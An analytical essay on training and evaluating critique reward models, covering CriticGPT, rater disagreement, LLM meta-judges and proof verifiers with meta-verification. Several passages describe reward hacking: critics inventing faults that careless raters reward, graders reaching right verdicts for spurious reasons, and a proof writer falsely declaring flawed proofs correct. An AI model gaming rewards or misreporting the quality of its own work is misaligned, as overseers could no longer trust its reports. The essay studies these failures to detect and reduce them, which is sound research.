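With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 3, the gain is 2.0 with one round, 2.6 with two and 3.3 with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before, while the total cost of paying raters keeps growing. These figures come from a calculation under simplifying assumptions, but a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

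These remedies do little about raters who prefer the worse critique. Fresh labels could entrench the problem, since raters who don't check an invented security hole will reward it again in every new batch. It helps to get raters to check more claims, by giving them more time, tools for running the code, or fewer claims to judge at once. This is expensive, but the checking may not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, lowering the unchecked share from 60% to 40% would change a factor of 58 in favour of the invented claim to a factor of 58 against it.

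## How well the scores hold up on new kinds of content

CriticGPT's contractors mostly compared critiques of short Python programs, but people ask ChatGPT about much more than Python. Content can be new to a critique reward model because the subject changes, for example from code to history, or because the faults change from bugs that people inserted to mistakes that models make on their own. It can also be new because training changes how the critic writes, or because a stronger model writes the answers.

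A critic can perform well on new content even if its reward model doesn't. Suppose a critic trained on code correctly points out a wrong date in a history answer. It may have learned the date during its original training on text, while the reward model would score an invented correction just as highly. Good results for the critic are therefore only weak evidence that the reward model's scores hold up, yet most studies measure only the critic.

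### From inserted bugs to natural ones

CriticGPT's lead over human critics was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones, but the test on natural bugs favoured the human critics.

McAleese and colleagues measured how often CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught inserted bugs, and how often their critiques of code with natural bugs were comprehensive. Without its search step, CriticGPT improved on ChatGPT more for inserted bugs than for natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

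The reward model may have caused this by giving low scores to correct remarks about unfamiliar faults. But the critic also trained on answers from the same dataset, so it rarely saw those faults and had few chances to be rewarded for reporting them, even if the reward model would have scored such reports highly. If that was the cause, the critic would need more varied answers to train on, but the reward model would need no new comparisons. McAleese and colleagues tested only the critic, so their result fits both explanations.

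The search step generally improved results on both kinds of bug, for ChatGPT's critiques as well as CriticGPT's, which is some evidence that the reward model's scores hold up. However, the search also makes critiques longer, and longer critiques catch more bugs even if the scores are worthless.

All these programs were short. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and none spanned multiple files. Saunders and colleagues saw no decline in their critic's performance on passages up to nearly twice as long as any it had trained on, but their task was summarising, and this result, too, is about the critic rather than the scores.

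### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, again without the search, on a large sample of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

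These figures don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding bad answers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, while the 6% covers all flawless-rated answers. Suppose there are 1,000 flawless-rated answers and the critic flags 250. Contractors would confirm 24% of the 250 as bad, or 60 answers. Second raters without critiques would mark down 6% of all 1,000, which is also 60, and these could be the same answers. If so, the critic would have saved people from reviewing the other 750 answers, but it would not have found anything that a second look would have missed. If the critic had flagged all 1,000, contractors would have confirmed 240 bad answers, four times as many as the second raters found. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share it flagged.

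The CriticGPT paper also gives no separate figure for answers that were not about code. If 40% of the flagged answers had been code, a success rate of 60% on code and zero on everything else would still give 24% overall. That is unlikely, but the critic could easily have done much worse outside code than the average suggests. Some contractors may also have believed false claims. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in the test, which is good evidence that it can find real faults outside code, but poor evidence of how reliably it does so.

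### Using the scores to decide what to review

The most direct evidence about the reward model comes from the same part of the project, where McAleese and colleagues put the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first. Reviewers then found more real problems and saw fewer hallucinated ones. The critic was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the scores.

Suppose people have time to review 200 of 1,000 flagged answers. If they choose at random and 24% are bad, they find 48 bad answers. If they instead review the 200 answers with the highest-scoring critiques and 40% are bad, they find 80 in the same time.

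McAleese and colleagues do not report how large the improvement was, and part of it may have come from the mix of subjects. If critiques of code scored higher and were also more often right, sorting by score would put code first. Reviewers would find more real problems even if the scores were useless within every other subject.

The content was also only partly new to the reward model, which had probably seen answers about history before, but not critiques of them. Its training data included ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT's answers, which presumably covered many subjects.

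### Critique scorers away from home

Studies of automatic graders provide some numbers. Li and colleagues trained a critique scorer on 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3, a collection of chatbot answers that people compared and commented on. They then used it to help train a grader on 60,000 pairs of answers, four-fifths of them from other sources. In one version, they froze the part of the scorer that decides which points a critique should cover. In the full version, this part kept adapting during training. The table shows how often the resulting 12-billion-parameter graders chose the right answer:

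| Reward for the grader | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 75.8% | 55.6% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts and frozen critique scorer | 77.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Verdicts and adapting critique scorer | 77.7% | 59.9% | 70.3% |

The frozen scorer helped on the kind of content it had learned from, but on RewardBench 2 the grader did slightly worse with it than with no critique scorer. That small loss could be noise. The lack of improvement is harder to explain as noise, because the adapting scorer added more than four points on the same test.

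Wang and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their predictor also learned only from HelpSteer3 critiques, yet its scores improved a grader on all seven of their tests, raising average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. They also tried training the predictor on other datasets, using crude labels based only on whether the verdict was right, and concluded that HelpSteer3 alone worked better. But the individual scores average 63.4% with HelpSteer3 alone and 63.3% with the extra data, so there was practically no difference. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the scores it is based on.)

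Both studies evaluate the predictor by the performance of the grader it trains. Their predictors estimate how well a critique covers the points people made, which is not quite the same as predicting which critique people prefer.

### Critics in new subjects

Critics often do well outside the subject they trained on. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Critique-RL* both found that critics gained more on less familiar material than on the kind they had trained on. In the first paper, a 72-billion-parameter model learned to criticise and correct solutions from mathematical examples alone. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 64.5% in mathematics and from 52.8% to 61.4% in science.

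In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic raised another model's accuracy from 84.6% to 86.6% on a familiar mathematics test, and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, which also covers physics, engineering and finance. However, the critic's verdicts on whether answers were right were 93% accurate on the familiar test and only 51% accurate on TheoremQA. Calling every original TheoremQA answer wrong would have been about 78% accurate. The critic could still help because there were few right answers for it to make wrong. A critic can therefore improve answers a lot while judging faults poorly, and judging faults well is what a reward model most needs to do.

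Moving from one programming language to another is a smaller change. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a critic on only Python examples to guide coding agents, then tested it on 300 tasks in nine other languages. Without the critic, the two agents tested solved 9.7% and 1.3% of the tasks, and the critic raised each figure by 2 percentage points. That is a real benefit for agents that solved so few tasks, but it amounts to about six extra tasks each.

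### Reward models for ordinary answers

Researchers have tested reward models on new content far more thoroughly for answers than for critiques. RewardBench 2 takes about 70% of its questions from real chats that earlier tests had not used, and its answers come from 20 models and some people. Leading reward models score far lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but much of the drop could come from the format. The original test had them pick the better of two answers, while most of the new one has them pick the only good answer among four. A reward model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

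Malik and colleagues find signs that new content affects results. Scores on the old and new tests were less closely related for other developers' models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the old test. Results also dropped sharply when a chatbot practised on one collection of questions using a reward model trained on another. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a reward model's knowledge of a subject seems to come largely from the model it is built on.

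A good score on one dataset can be a poor predictor of the score on another. In Li and colleagues' comparison, two public reward models scored 76.4% on HelpSteer3, but one scored 51% on RewardBench 2 and the other 65%.

Style can also mislead reward models. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 of them on right and wrong answers written in several styles, and even the best struggled to beat chance when the style favoured the wrong answer. By October 2026, the best public model in Li and colleagues' comparison averaged 82.7% on this test, but that average includes pairs in which style isn't misleading, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that these newer tests still rely largely on outdated or trivial instructions and answers, so the scores may overstate the models' ability.

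Training a reward model to reason doesn't guarantee large gains outside the areas it was trained on. *RM-OPD* (2026) combined the skills of reward models trained in three specialist areas into one model. Its accuracy on ordinary chat, which was outside those areas, rose from 59.4% before the training to 61.0%. On one test of creative writing, the combined model scored 65.0%, while a model trained on all three areas at once scored 67.7%.

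These weaknesses probably carry over to critiques. Scoring a critique of a chemistry answer, like scoring the answer itself, requires distinguishing true claims from false ones. A long, well-presented complaint about an imaginary fault could also score higher than a short, correct one, much as style skewed the scores in RM-Bench. However, the percentages for answers don't carry over to critiques. A critique may be easier to check than a whole answer because it names a specific fault, but human comparisons of critiques are scarcer and cover fewer subjects than comparisons of answers.

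### New critics and stronger answering models

Wang and colleagues measured how well their predictor scores critiques as training changes them. They froze one copy of the predictor and let another keep learning while the grader trained, then tested both on HelpSteer3. The copies began with similar accuracy, but the frozen one gradually got worse. The test material stayed the same, so the decline probably came from changes in how the grader wrote critiques. The correct scores came from a language model that compared each critique with a human one, so the result doesn't measure people's preferences directly.

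Reward models for answers have the same weakness. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Inserting random words only roughly simulates a change of author, but the survey also reports drops of up to 7% for some reward models when a different model wrote the answers.

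Training a model on work from more authors can help it score work by new authors. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task had succeeded, and measured how often it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one. For agents absent from the training data, this rate averaged 0.795 after training on one agent's attempts and 0.835 after training on two agents' attempts, compared with about 0.86 for agents in the training data. But on unfamiliar sets of tasks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, however many agents' attempts it was trained on. If critique reward models behave similarly, CriticGPT's reward model would have handled new critics much better than new subjects, because its training data included many versions of the critic but was mostly Python code.

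Answers from stronger models are harder to criticise. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but in over 30% of the strongest model's. Even when a summary had a flaw that labellers could find, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique if a stronger model had written the summary. Larger models were still better at criticising their own summaries than smaller models were at criticising theirs, because skill at criticising grew faster than the difficulty.

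A critic can sometimes judge answers from a model stronger than itself. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic on programming and tested it on GPT-4o's answers in several subjects. It was right 64.3% of the time, which the researchers found comparable to stronger models. Since both the subjects and the model writing the answers changed, the test can't separate their effects. McAleese and colleagues' critics did not significantly help people with hard competition programming problems. None of these results shows how well a reward model would score critiques of a stronger model's answers.

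### A test of the reward model itself

A direct test would freeze the reward model, collect new pairs of critiques, ask people which they prefer, and check how often the reward model agrees. To tell the shifts apart, researchers would change one thing at a time:

| Condition | Answers | Faults | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar content | Python, familiar model | Inserted | Familiar critics |
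| New subject | History or medicine, familiar model | Inserted | Familiar critics |
| New kind of fault | Python, familiar model | Natural | Familiar critics |
| New critic | Python, familiar model | Inserted | Critic after further training |
| New answering model | Python, stronger model | Inserted | Familiar critics |

Most of this has precedents. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests ordinary reward models on familiar content, then on reworded or translated answers, and then on new subjects. Yu and colleagues collected people's preferences between critiques on several kinds of task. Researchers could take new subjects from the tests Ryu and colleagues use for their critic, which include scientific papers, legal contracts and stories.

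People may also agree less in some conditions, such as when faults are harder to judge. Each pair of critiques therefore needs at least two raters, so that researchers can compare how often the reward model agrees with a rater to how often two raters agree. It would also be useful to compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer critique, because a model that can't beat this rule has learned little about faults.

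Researchers would need about 1,400 independent pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65%. Five conditions would take about 7,000 pairs, or about 9% of the number in CriticGPT's training data. An easier check is to add an invented fault to a sound critique and see whether its score falls. Nobody has to rate these pairs, since the altered critique is worse by design.

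The results would show developers what data to collect. If the reward model does worse only with the new critic, they can ask the same contractors to compare its latest critiques. If it does worse in history or medicine, they need raters who know those subjects, which would cost much more.

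## How well the scores hold up for new evaluators

A critique reward model can fail with new evaluators even on familiar content. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief critique of some program and 40% prefer a thorough one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the brief critique 0.41 higher, the same lead the invented security hole had when 60% of raters didn't check the claim. With the same drift penalty as in that example, a critic that initially wrote both critiques equally often would write the brief one 98% of the time after training, so the 40% who prefer the thorough one would almost never get it. If a team where only 30% prefer brevity then used the critic, most of its readers would usually get the critique they liked less, even though the reward model fit its original raters perfectly.

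A lead of 0.41 can therefore occur either because the minority wants something different or because only the minority checked the facts.

### Taste, expertise and care

Two raters can disagree because they want different things from a critique (taste), because only one knows enough to see that a claim is false (expertise), or because one didn't check (care).

The critique falsely claims that `n_lists` crashes when n is zero. A careless rater may accept that claim one day and reject it the next. A rater who doesn't know Python will accept it on both days, but will probably change their mind after watching the function return an empty list. Some raters will still prefer the critique after that as a matter of taste, because it explains the shared list and one false remark doesn't bother them much.

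| Source of disagreement | If the rater judges again | If the rater learns which claims are true | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Same choice | Same choice | Scores that depend on the reader |
| Expertise | Same choice | Choice may change | Raters who know the subject, or a known bug |
| Care | Choice may change | Choice may change | More time, spot checks, several raters per pair |

Collecting more judgements of each pair mainly reduces errors from carelessness, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. It doesn't correct errors caused by a gap in knowledge that all the evaluators share. Where evaluators differ in taste, it only gives a more precise estimate of what the majority prefers.

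Cooper and colleagues' experts probably disagreed more because of misreadings and slips than because of differences in taste, since only three large disagreements remained after discussion. But most of those experts were co-authors of the same paper, so their tastes may have been unusually similar.

### Evidence from critiques

CriticGPT's contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but McAleese and colleagues report that the contractors occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

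Inflated self-ratings could have affected the reward model quite a lot. In a task with an inserted bug, one of the four critiques was the contractor's own, so it appeared in three of the six pairs. By the earlier estimate of 7,300 such tasks, that makes about 22,000 pairs, or 28% of the training pairs. The contractors' explanations averaged 126 tokens and the models' critiques of the same code averaged 310, so the inflated ratings may have trained the reward model to favour short critiques that make a single point. But some of the high ratings were surely deserved, because the contractor's explanation always described a real bug.

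No contractor rated their own critique in the evaluation, so self-rating doesn't explain CriticGPT's lead over human critics. But the same pool of contractors supplied the judgements for both training and evaluation. OpenAI had told them what to favour and answered their questions in a shared chat channel, so the reward model partly learned the standards these contractors shared. A security auditor who wants every possible weakness reported might rank the same critiques quite differently. The results are therefore weak evidence of how other evaluators would judge CriticGPT.

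Saunders and colleagues also used the same pool of labellers to train their critic and to test whether it helped people. They describe the critic's effect as making the labellers more careful. They thought it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written, because it had only imitated people. It could remind labellers of faults they already knew how to spot, but it might be less useful to an evaluator who knew more than they did.

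One part of that project did use evaluators with a different view of the answers, namely the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries. They judged critiques of their summaries that other labellers had written without help, and accepted 73% as valid. They knew exactly where the planted flaw was, which should have made them better judges, but they may have rejected some critiques defensively because the work was their own.

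Evaluators can also differ in strictness. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), expert arbiters each scored eight language-model critiques of academic articles, and their average scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.4. The arbiters didn't all see the same critiques, which accounts for some of the range, but a 3 is probably higher praise from the harshest arbiter than from the most generous one. Pairwise training avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings, but regression and training on yes-or-no helpfulness labels don't avoid it.

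Developers could test a critique reward model against outside labels that are already public. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data science professionals, each with more than ten years' experience, judged 1,131 critiques that language models had written about individual steps taken by AI agents in customer service and data analysis. They found 49% right about both the error and the reason for it. Another 26% pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and the remaining 25% objected to a step that was fine.

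The three annotators agreed well, but they had trained together and discussed practice cases until they shared a standard, so their agreement doesn't show what an untrained programmer would think. They also saw everything the agent did after the step being judged, while the critics saw only the steps up to that point. A reward model could disagree with the annotators' labels just because it hadn't seen what happened later.

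### Experts and crowd workers

The best measurements of how changing the raters affects the results come from comparisons of answers rather than critiques. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too. Even on those pairs, the experts and the crowd workers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time (counting ties as a verdict) and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

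A reward model that reproduced the crowd's verdicts perfectly would therefore pick the option the experts rejected in about one in eleven of these pairs. The rate across the whole collection could be higher, because pairs on which everyone in a pool agrees are probably easier. Jha's estimates for all the pairs range from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within a pool.

Across the whole collection, the two pools' majorities differed about equally often whether the models that wrote the answers were close in quality or far apart, so close calls don't seem to explain the differences. In a second collection, which compares a benchmark's authors with recruited experts, the two groups picked opposite winners at a similar rate (8.5% of 246 cases).

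Yet both pools ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Changing the pool moved a chatbot's win rate by at most 2.8 points, because disagreements in one direction mostly cancelled those in the other. If the same holds for critiques, CriticGPT's 63% win rate over human critics on natural bugs would stay well above 50% with different raters, but two critics less than a point apart could swap places. Jha calculates that with ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range, a change of pool would alter the ranking 86% of the time.

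This cancelling doesn't help a critic in training, because the critic will write more of whatever its own pool of raters likes, even if another pool doesn't. Jha expects the disagreement between pools to carry over into training but did not train a reward model to test this.

This is hard to study partly because developers often discard the necessary data. Jha tried two other datasets but could use neither, because one had a single rater per conversation and the other gave only combined scores, with no record of who rated what.

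### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Instead of one number, a reward model can predict an average score m and a spread s for each critique. If raters' scores follow a normal distribution, then

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

To see what the spread adds, take four invented critiques:

| Critique | Average | Spread | Loses to the solid critique | Beats the poor critique |
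|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1.00 | 0.2 | – | over 99% |
| Slightly weaker | 0.93 | 0.2 | 60% | over 99% |
| Divisive | 0.70 | 1.2 | 60% | 72% |
| Poor | 0.00 | 0.2 | over 99% | – |

The slightly weaker critique and the divisive one both lose to the solid one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those results must give them the same score, so it can't also fit their very different records against the poor critique, whereas a model with spreads can fit both. A developer who doesn't know who the readers will be could train a critic on the average minus the spread, which is 0.73 for the weaker critique and −0.5 for the divisive one, so that the critic learns to avoid dividing its readers.

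*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models of this kind on chatbot answers that several people have compared. It uses the split between raters as the training target and compares the results with those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. Comparisons alone don't determine how large the spreads are, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. The spread also doesn't show which readers like the divisive critique, and a developer would need to know that to give it to them.

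To predict what a particular rater will prefer, the reward model needs information about that rater. Its score becomes r(q, a, c, u), where u could be a description of the rater or a few of their past choices. If raters fell into two groups and followed their group's preference 85% of the time, the majority of three past choices would correctly identify a new rater's group 94% of the time. Real raters won't divide so neatly, but the calculation suggests that simple preferences, such as one for brevity, may not take much data to learn.

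*PrefMoE* (2026) tests a related design on simulated control tasks, which are very different from critiques. Its reward model contains several specialised parts and a router that chooses between them. The researchers raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Their model's results hardly changed, while those of a model that used one shared network for everyone's preferences fell sharply. A method designed to filter out mislabelled comparisons also got worse. The researchers explain that it removes random errors, so it helps little when people consistently want different things.

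Saunders and colleagues suggested a simpler way to serve different readers: a strong critic could list the possible faults in an answer, and each reader could rank the ones they care about without having to find them all themselves. They worried that critiques would otherwise be a poor training signal for subjective tasks, where it may be impossible to write an answer that nobody can fault. For example, one reader of a news summary may want more background, and another may find the background slanted. They also thought critiques might reduce some disagreements, for instance by telling a labeller that a word is a slur. They did not test either idea. For the first to work, the list would have to include faults that matter only to a minority, and a critic trained hard on a single score will have learned to leave those out.

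Adapting the score to each reader is risky when readers differ in expertise or care. If someone never checks claims about security holes, a reward model fitted to that person's choices will give high scores to critiques that invent them, and a critic trained on those scores will invent them too. It seems safer to adapt only to matters of taste. CriticGPT's separate questions would allow this, since a developer could score missed bugs and fake problems the same way for everyone and let each reader decide how much length and nitpicking should count.

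### Language models as judges of critiques

Developers can also have a language model judge the critiques. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "meta-judge" for a model that evaluates other judges' scores, reasons or critiques. It notes that a meta-judge is faster than a person and easier to use on a large scale. However, a meta-judge is another evaluator with its own preferences and gaps in knowledge.

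The simplest method is to show the model two critiques and ask which is better. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more careful method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into single claims and checks each one. Precision is the share of the scored critique's claims that are true, recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the scored critique covers, and F1 combines the two as before.

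One example in the paper says that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them "is an injured athlete in bed", and asks which one. The answer under review was wrong: it said Kevin. The critique called this answer correct and complained only that the explanation was unclear. Five of the critique's seven claims were true, including that Nick is injured, and it covered two of the five claims in the reference critique. So precision is 5/7, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 20/39, or 51% (the paper misprints it as 10/39). That seems generous for a critique that approved a wrong answer. Every claim counts equally, so minor true claims can offset a mistake about the main point.

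GPT-4 was good at checking single claims, with 85% to 89% of its verdicts matching the human labels, about as many as for a person who tried the same task. Sun and colleagues then tested whether the method could pick the better of two critiques, using pairs that language models had written about 100 answers:

| Method | Picked the better critique |
|---|---|
| MetaCritique with GPT-4 | 77% |
| GPT-4 compares the two critiques directly | 55% |
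| GPT-4 scores each critique from 1 to 7 | 33% |

The last figure is below chance, probably because the two critiques often got the same score. But the comparison favours MetaCritique, because the "better" critique was the one with the higher F1 when people answered the same questions about the same claims, and those people were not asked which critique they preferred.

F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, though readers may value them differently. Based on the human labels, critiques written by people had a precision of 88% and a recall of 49%, while those written by models had 72% and 53%. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 63% and 61%. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false alarms would probably choose the human critiques, while one who wants coverage might choose the models'. Sun and colleagues consider recall unsuitable for creative tasks, since no reference critique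 could contain all the reasonable suggestions.

A further experiment avoids the circular definition of "better". GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each critique, and people compared the revisions. They preferred the revision based on MetaCritique's choice 51% to 27%, with the rest tied. When GPT-4 chose a critique by comparing the two directly, people preferred the revision based on the critique it had rejected, 50% to 29%. But when GPT-4 compared the revisions, it favoured the one based on the critique it had chosen, 44% to 33%. So a developer who used GPT-4 both to pick critiques and to check the results would have concluded that its choices led to better revisions, although people preferred the other ones.

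These results are from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. They do well when they have a reliable list of faults to check against, as in SWR-Bench's test of code reviews, but judging without one remains harder. Jha tested three open models from 2026 on ordinary answers, and all three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. They also reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Developers can deal with these reversals by asking in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts, but after Jha did this, the models still agreed more with the crowd workers.

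*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) raises a similar concern about expertise in medicine. Clinical specialists and leading language models made the same blind comparisons of answers to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.07 for a panel of models voting together. Voting can reduce the effect of individual models' mistakes, but it can't make up for knowledge that all of them lack.

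Some published agreement figures also make model judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studies summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, finds that when human raters disagree, comparing a model with their pooled verdict often makes it appear to match or beat people. In the earlier case of equally hard pairs, any two raters agree 75% of the time. A model exactly as good as one rater would match the majority of three raters on 81% of pairs, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than any single rater. The model would then seem six points better than people. It should instead be compared with a fourth human rater, who would also match the majority 81% of the time.

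## Scoring the critiques that automatic graders write

An automatic grader can pick the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose a grader compares two versions of `n_lists`, the buggy `[[]] * n` and the correct `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and writes that the second is better because it is easier to read. The verdict is right, but the critique misses the bug, which is that every element of `[[]] * n` is the same list. The same grader might well choose the buggy version if it had neater comments.

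Developers usually train these graders, called generative reward models, by reinforcement learning. The grader writes a critique and then a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what the critique says. This kind of reward works better for mathematics problems, because a bad argument seldom ends in the right number. But a grader choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. If it recognizes the real difference in half of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Training then reinforces the critiques behind those guesses as strongly as the good ones.

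### How often a correct verdict has a flawed critique

Wang and colleagues and *R-Align* both measured this on HelpSteer3, where annotators wrote which of two chatbot answers they preferred and why. A correct verdict counts as flawed if the grader's critique leaves out the points that decided the annotators' choice. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the grader's points with the human critiques. *R-Align* had Gemini 3 Pro merge three annotators' comments into one reference explanation, then judge whether the grader had found the same deciding factors.

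| Grader | Flawed, compared with the human critiques | Flawed, compared with the merged explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | – |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 44.2% | – |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | – | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | – | 59.0% |

These are all percentages of the grader's correct verdicts, not of all its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 82% of the pairs in Wang and colleagues' test, so about 21% of all its verdicts were correct but badly explained. On mathematics problems, the same researchers found almost no correct answers with invalid reasoning.

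Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure in the first column is more than twice its figure in the second, so the figures depend heavily on how one decides whether two critiques match. Neither column shows how many critiques were wrong, because a grader also counts as flawed if it chooses the right answer by finding a real fault that the annotators overlooked. *R-Align* acknowledges this problem but considers it minor in practice, since strong models mostly give the same reasons as the reference. This is fairly convincing, because GPT-5 did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro even though a Gemini model wrote the reference and judged the match.

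In the worst result, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a flawed critique. Lucky guesses can't explain all of these, because the grader was right on 74.7% of the pairs, so guessing would account for about a third of its correct verdicts. Some of the other flawed critiques may have given valid reasons that were missing from the reference. The grader may also have relied on features such as formatting, which often accompany the better answer without making it better.

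Relying on such features is dangerous when the grader's verdicts are used to train a chatbot, because the chatbot can learn to produce the features. *R-Align* describes a test of this with two graders, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each grader to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward kept rising in both runs, but the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

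Across seven graders, the average test score of the chatbot trained with each grader had a correlation of 0.95 with how often that grader was right for matching reasons on HelpSteer3, but only 0.37 with how often it was right at all. This contrast depends almost entirely on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, so ordinary accuracy predicted the results nearly as well. The experiment shows that training with an accurate grader can still produce a chatbot that scores poorly, but six or seven graders are too few to show how much better a measure of critique quality would be than accuracy at predicting when this happens.

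### Checking the faults that a proof grader reports

Shao and colleagues dealt with the problem in mathematical proofs, where the grader scores one proof at a time. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader, which they call a verifier, learned to summarise the faults in a proof and predict its score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward was

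R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't.

A verifier can easily earn this reward without understanding the proof. One that always answered 0.5 would get at least half the maximum every time. More seriously, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the gap it reports in the argument.

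So the experts also scored the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores by reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward. It looks for problems in the analysis before scoring it. In other words, it is a critique reward model that predicts an expert's rating instead of a choice between critiques. Its score R_meta then became part of the verifier's reward:

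R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, a good score in one can't make up for a zero in another. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 for an invented reason now earns nothing. A verifier that finds the real gap but underestimates how serious it is, giving the proof 0.5, would earn 0.25 if the meta-verifier scored its analysis 0.5. If the terms were added, the first verifier would still earn something for giving the correct score.

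On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. Training had pushed the verifier towards analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, so the average would probably have risen even if some of the gain came from analyses that only looked well founded. Scores from experts who had not seen the earlier analyses would be much better evidence. The equal accuracy is more informative, since it shows that the extra requirement did not harm the proof scores.

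### From grading proofs to writing them

The verifier then served as the reward model for a model that writes proofs. At first the reward was simply the verifier's score for the proof. But Shao and colleagues found that when the proof writer had to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

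R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment. It is R_score × R_meta as before, but R_score now compares the writer's score for its own proof with the verifier's.

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer calls it perfect and 0.24 if the writer correctly explains why it fails. Admitting a flaw therefore earns more than hiding it, and fixing it earns more still. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with experts checking its proofs. Those results came from the whole system, which also generated and checked large numbers of candidate proofs, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

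As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and expert labels took longer to collect. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts a head start by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Then they automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes several meta-verification judgements, and the fault counts as confirmed if most of them accept it.
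3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
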